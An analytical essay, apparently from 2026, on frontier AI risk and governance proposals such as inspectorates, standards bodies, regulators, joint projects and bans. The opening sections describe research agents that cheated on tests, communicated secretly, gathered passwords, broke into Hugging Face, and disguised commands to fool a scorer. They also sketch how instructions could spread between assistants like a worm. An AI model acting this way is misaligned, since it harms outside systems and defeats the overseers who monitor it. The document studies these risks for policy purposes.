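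Future models may be less misaligned. OpenAI found that agents' cheating and secret communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. It is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In a later test, giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made it over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. The newest of the three Claude models was the only one that stopped on its own, though Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. However, Amodei's scenario could still happen if a single developer failed to prevent such behaviour.

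METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so a much more capable swarm within a year is plausible. But better hacking alone would not be enough to sustain a botnet. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, and early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. To keep running after its developer shut it down, a swarm would need computing power elsewhere, and an ordinary hijacked computer is too small to run a frontier model.

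The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, describes a way around this problem. OpenAI's agents changed their behaviour in response to messages from other agents. AI personal assistants that read email and shared documents might do the same, and pass the messages on to other assistants. The instructions would spread like a computer worm, using computing power that other people already pay for. No one has seen this happen on a large scale.

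Amodei's scenario also requires defences to fail. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a strong reason to doubt that the same attack would succeed again at OpenAI. But models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and records of their actions can also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had disguised some commands as other commands. The disguised commands were small tests of ways to fool the scorer, but the same method could mislead a person. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon, and some of the people running them may not monitor them at all.

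The Hugging Face incident is therefore good evidence that a more capable swarm could cause serious harm, but much weaker evidence that one could take over the internet by September 2027.

### Poor security or a machine with its own aims

Some security specialists saw the incidents as a failure of ordinary security. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not been monitoring their agents in real time. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended old precautions, such as isolating any computer that runs untrusted code and limiting what each password gives access to. It described only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

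They are largely right about the causes. OpenAI overlooked warnings, left its best monitoring off and gave agents tasks they could not complete. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own.

OpenAI's agents had no evident desire for survival or power. They were trying to pass a test, but an agent that will attack strangers' computers for a better score is dangerous even without a grand ambition. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, though nobody had told them to. The agents also used previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them, so routine precautions might not have been enough.

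The security objection also partly supports the case for standards. If careless testing let the agents out, shared rules on isolation and monitoring could prevent many similar incidents. The objection is a better argument against treating the incident as proof that AI wants to take over than it is against standards.

### The staff letter

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the signatories were anonymous. Amodei and Pachocki signed.

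The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It says society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

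The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They gave no date and no probability of disaster, and did not explicitly mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused them of downplaying the danger. thezvi replied that the cautious wording had let people with different views of the risk sign.

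About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed the letter, according to a rough count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers want a way to slow AI development, but weak evidence of what most employees think, because those who did not sign may have disagreed or not wanted to take a public position.

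### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a much blunter warning. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, in a post that Fortune (2026) reported had more than 150 million views. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, rather than fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

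Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

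In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. He recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That did not happen, which is a reason not to accept an insider's alarm on trust. Hubinger's claim is harder to check against events because it covers ten years and allows for an almost 90% chance that humanity survives.

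### What a 10% estimate rests on

An estimate of the chance of extinction, like Hubinger's, is a judgement that combines several uncertain steps, because no one can calculate the chance from past cases. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that losing control would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives 10%. Someone who put the first chance at 20% and kept the other two would get 4%. So people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can still give very different estimates if they disagree about when it will arrive.

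Estimates can also refer to different events. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CBS News that the chance of losing control of AI in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if the race to build superintelligence continued without limits. His figure is compatible with Hubinger's because people could lose control of AI without dying out, and the two estimates cover different periods and conditions.

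Insiders see unreleased models and know how well current alignment methods work, so their view of the first two of these steps deserves attention. But they have no special knowledge of whether losing control would kill everyone, and no forecaster has a track record on that question.

Altman argues that the decision should not depend on the exact number, because neither a 10% chance of catastrophe nor a 0.1% chance is acceptable. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Even someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is 100 times too high would have good reason to spend heavily on reducing the risk.

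Taken literally, though, Altman's standard would be very hard for any developer to meet, because nobody can show that the risk from superintelligence is below 0.1% when estimates depend so much on judgement. Requiring developers to prove this before building superintelligence would be close to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants.

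## Who would set and enforce global standards

The developers' third premise is that no company can safely hold back on its own. A company whose models fall behind loses customers, money and staff to its rivals, as Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* explained. Short delays are evidently possible. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Neither company has shown that it could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

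An outside body's job would depend on how much a developer gains by racing while others slow down. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow and 1 if both race, and a developer that slows alone gets 0. If racing alone gets a developer 2 points, each will slow as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so they only need a reliable way to check on each other. If racing alone gets it 4 points, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement will hold only if racing carries a penalty of more than 1 point.

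Developers' statements leave open whether inspection would be enough to enforce standards or whether penalties would also be needed. At Davos in January, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Altman and Brockman complain mainly that they cannot see how careful other laboratories are. If that is the whole problem, inspection could solve it. But Altman has also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to rivals, Inc. Russia reported. If a company expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, it would have a lot to gain by cheating, and standards would need penalties as well as inspection.

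Developers and their critics have proposed five main designs. The table lists Hassabis's proposal separately from the companies' version because the companies dropped an important part.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | If a model or developer fails | China | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | An international authority | The authority | Limits on deployment | Would have to take part | None |
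| Standards body, Hassabis's version | A US body with government oversight | The body, with federal agencies | Nothing at first, later no release in the US | Same rules for Chinese models, but no way to compel testing | End of 2026 |
| Standards body, the companies' version | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's own body | Outside auditors it certifies | Not announced | No role announced | End of 2026 or early 2027 |
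| Statutory regulator | Congress and a regulator | An agency or approved private testers | Government blocks or reverses the release | Could join a coalition of democracies later, if it met their standards | None |
| Joint project | The project or its member states | Not specified | Not specified | Could be a member or a rival | None |
| Prohibition | Governments, by law and treaty | Not specified | Development is illegal | Agreements with other countries, backed by deterrence | No date, but supporters want action now |

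### An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI proposed an international authority to oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Individual countries would still decide what an AI may say.

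Altman reportedly still favours this design. At a staff meeting in mid-October 2026, The Information reported, he described three ways the race to superintelligence could end: an international agency, a merger of the main laboratories, or a single company powerful enough to cut its rivals off from chips. The agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world uses, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to promote.

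The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checks what governments declare. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal containers and review camera footage. Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to places where a government might be hiding something.

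The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a reactor or impose sanctions. If its board finds that a country has broken the rules, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking its declared material. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

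The treaty also does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept inspections, though all five have volunteered some sites. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require inspections in the two countries that build most frontier models. To do so, an agency would need more authority over the great powers than the IAEA has ever had.

Inspectors would also find AI harder to track than nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, and the IAEA has long counted 8 kilograms as enough. OpenAI said in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", and this is true of the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that are hard to hide and the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as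 researchers find better methods. If it halved every year, a threshold set today would have to be 32 times lower in five years to catch equally capable models, and many more organisations would by then have that much compute.

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a hidden stock of it is suspicious in itself. AI chips have many civilian uses, so inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would still not know whether the chips were training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A finished model is a set of files that takes far less compute to run than to train, and anyone who steals the files can copy them freely.

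The main objection to an international agency is that it needs the consent of the governments it would restrain. In 2023 OpenAI responded by proposing to build the agency in stages, starting with voluntary rules. This would give inspectors time to develop and test their methods, but it would not give the US or Chinese government a reason to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres. OpenAI has not explained what would persuade them.

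### A self-regulator for AI developers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most firms to belong to it before they can sell securities to the public. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

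In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of where it came from or whether its developer had published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

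The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter at first. Eventually it would write its own secret tests so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Hassabis also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers. Industry would pay most of its costs, but independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body working within months, ideally before the end of the year.

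The timing of the review is a weakness. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model shortly before launch. More importantly, a model can do harm long before its developer plans to release it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an unreleased model. Altman said in September that developers' safety policies had focused too much on releasing finished models and that the industry now had to make development itself safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

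TechCentral noted that Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. Exclusion from the US market would matter to a company that sells access to its models there, but much less to one that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Zhipu did this with its latest model in the summer, and no authority can recall a model once people have copied it.

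Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed Hassabis's plan, to varying degrees. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then started work on it, but by late September they planned to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In October the three companies still disagreed about key points, according to Inc. Russia.

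Without federal backing, the authority would lack the legal power that makes FINRA effective. A stockbroker expelled from FINRA generally has to stop trading with the public, whereas an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the authority and carry on. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". A voluntary body could still help developers who would slow down if they could see others doing so, but it would do little about a developer determined to win.

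In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". The best argument for this is that three companies can agree on tests sooner than Congress can pass a law. Regulators could later adopt the tests that had worked, much as Hassabis intended.

Competitors Meta and Nvidia also object that the authority would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller companies, Infobae reported. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's framework partly answers this by exempting any model below the frontier thresholds. But a growing company would eventually reach the thresholds and have to pass tests that its largest competitors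 helped write and pay for. An independent majority on the board would therefore matter even more to companies like Cohere than to the three founders.

### A regulator with the power to block models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed powers over AI similar to those the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has over aircraft. The FAA must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. It can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

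Under Amodei's plan, the law would require independent tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. A public agency could run the tests itself, or it could authorise and inspect private testers, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

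Aviation also shows how private testing can go wrong. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Using third-party testers, as Amodei proposes, is safer, but they could still become too friendly with developers who chose and paid them.

Amodei uses compute as his threshold, while Hassabis uses benchmark scores. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator could prepare. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do more directly, but they aren't available until the model exists. A compute threshold also becomes less reliable as methods improve, which would be a problem for an international inspectorate too.

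Amodei acknowledges an objection to his own plan, which is that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses." Lawmakers can also write detailed rules for the wrong risks. He says that if Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it would very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that mattered little. For these reasons, he supported only disclosure laws until 2026. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and he limits those rules to four areas, partly so that they do not become a general power over AI.

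A government could also abuse the power to block models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models days after their launch, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide. Negotiating their return took two and a half weeks, with no established procedure to follow. According to TechCentral, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that officials could use the same controls against any company that became inconvenient. In his proposal, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

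The episode arguably supports Amodei, because it showed that the US government can already block a model without any agreed test. A statute with clear criteria would be more predictable. However, officials could bypass either the statute or Hassabis's standards body unless Congress also limited their use of export controls.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, also published in June, would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but would not let it approve or block them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic matters most when tests find a model too dangerous to deploy, and a commentator quoted in that article pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear what should happen then.

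Amodei wants democracies to extend his rules abroad by forming a coalition with compatible standards. Members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the standards, so the coalition would become more attractive as it grew. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but thinks the coalition would be worth having even if some countries stayed out.

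China's state-run China Daily called Amodei's September proposal for pacing, which also aimed to preserve America's lead, a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The criticism is self-interested, but there is a real difficulty behind it. Chip controls may give democracies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to see safety standards as a way of holding it back.

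### One joint project

A merger would end the race between developers. In his October talk, Altman called this the "Demis plan", after an idea that Hassabis had about ten years ago. The leading laboratories would merge, or work under one organisation that supplied models to its member countries. The plan follows the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. OpenAI had similarly suggested in 2023 that major governments could set up a project for many existing efforts to join.

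With only one project, nobody would need to release a model early to stay ahead of a competitor. Members could also see one another's work, so they could check on each other much more easily than under the other designs.

CERN is an awkward comparison, though. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so member states lose little by sharing. A project building superintelligence could not safely publish its models, and its members would see them as a source of military power. The members would have to agree on who could use the models and for what.

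The main objection is that a joint project would concentrate power. Altman has warned both that people could lose control to AI and that one company, country or person could gain too much power from it. A merger might reduce the first danger while increasing the second. The reply is that a project answerable to many governments would be less dangerous than a private winner. In Altman's third path, such a winner gets self-improving AI first, becomes far richer than everyone else and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. He told staff that this outcome was "terrible" and that he had included it only for completeness, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* and Infobae.

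A joint project would end the race only if every serious competitor joined it. If American and European laboratories merged but Chinese ones did not, two large projects would replace several smaller ones. The two might negotiate more easily than a dozen companies would, but each would have more resources to race with.

### A ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban think the other designs regulate something nobody should be building yet. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban that would last until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

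Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, considers pacing useless against the danger of extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposed that countries ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with one another and work to deter anyone else from building it. His ban would not cover other AI, including AI for science and defence. He argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that no technical solution in sight would let people control AI vastly more capable than themselves.

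Whether pacing is useless depends on that last claim. Slowing down would greatly reduce the danger if researchers could solve alignment with a few more years of work, but would only postpone the disaster if they could not. Nobody knows which is true. The institute's conditions cover both possibilities, because the ban would last until researchers had succeeded, but the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached agreement.

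*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, called such proposals unrealistic and ineffectual. It argued that AI able to design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, so banning it would give up protection against many threats, including natural ones. This argument is weaker against Miotti's actual proposal, since he would allow AI for medicine. Defence may also be harder than attack. Amodei thinks that in biology "attackers have a strong advantage relative to defenders".

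Drawing the line between permitted AI and banned superintelligence would be difficult. A law has to stop developers before they build a superintelligence, so it cannot depend on whether a finished system outperforms every human. It would need a limit on something measurable, such as compute or test scores. In practice, the ban would then resemble the capability limits that Altman and Brockman propose. However, they would let those limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop, according to InfoCom.

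In 2023, OpenAI objected that a ban would require something like global surveillance, because superintelligence becomes cheaper to build each year and more groups are trying. While frontier models still need vast data centres, however, governments could enforce a ban with the same inspections that an international agency would use. If the necessary compute fell far enough, governments would have to monitor many ordinary computers, and the civil liberties case against a ban would be much stronger. An early ban would therefore be easier to enforce, but governments would have to agree to it before they had clear proof of the danger.

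Lord Hunt, a British politician who supports a moratorium, argues that countries have reached agreements on contentious issues before and that none of them wants to lose control of its own military systems. They do share this interest, but each country might prefer a ban that everyone else obeyed and it did not. In that kind of race, checking compliance is not enough on its own.

### OpenAI's plan for linked standards

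On 21 September 2026, two days before Altman spoke at the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a plan for a smaller first step, in which the United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* reported OpenAI's concern that each country would otherwise develop its own tests and reporting rules, making it harder to compare risks or deal with incidents that cross borders. Many governments also lack the expertise to write good tests alone.

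CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work on standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists ten countries whose AI safety institutes could take part, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Kenya, but not China. The first standards would cover how fast AI research is becoming automated and how much of it already runs without people. Others would define which automated research needs immediate human review and how companies classify, track and report incidents.

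Incident reporting may be the most useful part. Google and OpenAI both waited until September to disclose break-ins that their agents had carried out in July or earlier. Each company now decides what is serious enough to report, and when. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes common severity levels and reporting thresholds, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings. If developers had to report severe incidents to regulators within days, other developers could check their own systems for the same fault before it caused more damage.

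OpenAI stresses that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is compatible with OpenAI's call in June for compulsory testing by CAISI, because the United States could require a test that the international standard left voluntary.

Building codes work in roughly this way, and OpenAI cited them as a model in November 2025. In the United States, private organisations write model codes for fire and electrical safety. Cities and states turn them into law, and their inspectors can refuse to approve a building. The codes save lives because inspectors enforce them. OpenAI's plan covers writing standards but leaves enforcement to governments that may not want to do it.

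OpenAI also compares its proposal with international cooperation on financial stability. Wheeler told TechCentral that the Basel committee, which sets rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, succeeded because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. When the task force blacklists a country, for example, foreign banks become more reluctant to do business there. A comparable penalty for AI might be losing access to advanced chips. Amodei's coalition would use this penalty, but OpenAI's plan does not mention it.

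The plan is compatible with any of the five designs, since an inspectorate, a regulator or a treaty would all need agreed measurements. It could also start sooner than most of them. It would give developers who would slow down if others did some of the information they lack, but it would not penalise those who carried on.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is an agreement to produce less, which leaves customers paying more or getting less. An agreement between developers to improve their models more slowly may be similar.

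On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which is named in the suit as SpaceXAI. They seek to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, and their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September. The plaintiffs also cite the July staff letter, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object only to companies slowing down together, which the developers say is necessary, and not to a company slowing down by itself.

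The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself, and vague public statements like Musk's are weak evidence of an agreement. A detailed pact on the pace of development would be much easier to challenge.

Safety might not be a sufficient defence for such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The developers' third premise comes close to that argument.

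Courts are usually more tolerant of shared safety standards if the process for setting them is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. Gomez fears something similar from the largest AI laboratories. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the least legal risk if it tested models and certified auditors, and the most if it told its members how fast to develop AI.

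Amodei wants the US government to help with safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. They are partly talking about different measures. Developers can let in auditors, publish test results and report incidents without making agreements with their rivals. A joint slowdown is legally much riskier, and Amodei's caution about that is justified.

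The antitrust risk also depends on the design. A statutory regulator largely avoids it, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Courts have shielded some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust claims because a federal agency supervised it, so Hassabis's original plan might have given developers similar protection. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without federal oversight, they gave up that possible protection and the power to compel compliance. A merger of the leading laboratories would probably need the government's explicit approval.

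## What the proposed standards would require of developers

Amodei and OpenAI have both proposed rules that would apply before a company releases a model, and in some cases before it finishes training one. Amodei's rules mostly cover what a developer must do and whom it must let into its offices. OpenAI's would limit how capable a model may become before its developer must show that enough safeguards are in place. Both proposals are still outlines. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Amodei's limit on self-improvement has no bill text or sponsor, and OpenAI has not yet set its first limit.

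### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei set out a three-step plan for pacing AI development. In the first step, every frontier developer would give independent "embedded evaluators" the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI improves without checks. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

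Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but he considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If two companies agreed not to use their newest models for AI research for two months, neither could confirm from outside that the other was complying, but an evaluator with access to both companies' records could.

Governments would be mostly responsible for the third step, but it would also require developers to improve their security. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Without that protection, a company that ignored the agreement could copy the work of companies that followed it.

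Amodei also says developers should use the extra time for alignment research. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes one or two more years of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

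Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would probably take many years. The United States does not have a lead of many years over China, so Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would have to lead to an international one. The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is, and it affects how much to expect from the rules below, most of which would provide months of extra time.

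### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Who would check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Independent auditors | What makes an assessment good enough |
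| Testing and auditing | Submit its models to mandatory tests | Government agencies or testers they license | How much risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee | The evaluators themselves | How much they may see in practice |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Perhaps the embedded evaluators | Which models and which research the rule covers |
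| Pacing | Improve its safeguards before a model passes a capability threshold | A government agency | The thresholds and the matching safeguards |

A federal law based on these principles would set a minimum. Amodei thinks states should be free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule, as InfoCom explains in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

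### Risk assessments and mandatory tests

Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. Amodei now wants them to start earlier, when a company begins training a model or using it internally, and to include alignment, monitoring and security. This would cover unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. Because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, its assessment before training would have to be a forecast based on earlier models and the compute it planned to use.

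A company could also write a long assessment that left out whatever was most worrying. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any law could specify a report that a reluctant developer would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic has one safety framework written to satisfy California's law and a separate one of its own. An auditor can more easily check whether a report's statements are true than notice what is missing. Amodei concedes this about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his statement that "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes having evaluators inside the company who can see what the reports leave out.

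Large developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, but a law would change what happens after a bad result. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and in November he proposed extending this power to training and internal use. He again asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects judgements to be disputed whatever the procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

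Anthropic has at least once supported a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill it was promoting in Congress in October would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. These figures set the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. Two officials could agree that a model might kill more than 50 people and still disagree about whether a 1% chance was enough to halt it.

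### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. For example, if a company claimed in a risk report that a monitor read every agent's reasoning, an evaluator could search the logs for periods when somebody had switched the monitor off. OpenAI was not using its best monitoring when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an outside tester who saw only the finished model could not have known that.

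Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and check whether the bank could survive heavy losses. They watch the bank all year because its position can change a great deal between its published accounts. Likewise, an AI model can gain a dangerous ability during training, months before its developer publishes anything about it.

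Bank examiners have much more power than AI evaluators now have. They work for the government, so a bank cannot turn them away, and their agencies can order it to fix a problem or limit its business. METR's staff worked at Anthropic because the company invited them, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to admit evaluators, but the government would hold the power to block a model. Evaluators would need a quick, protected way to report their findings to officials.

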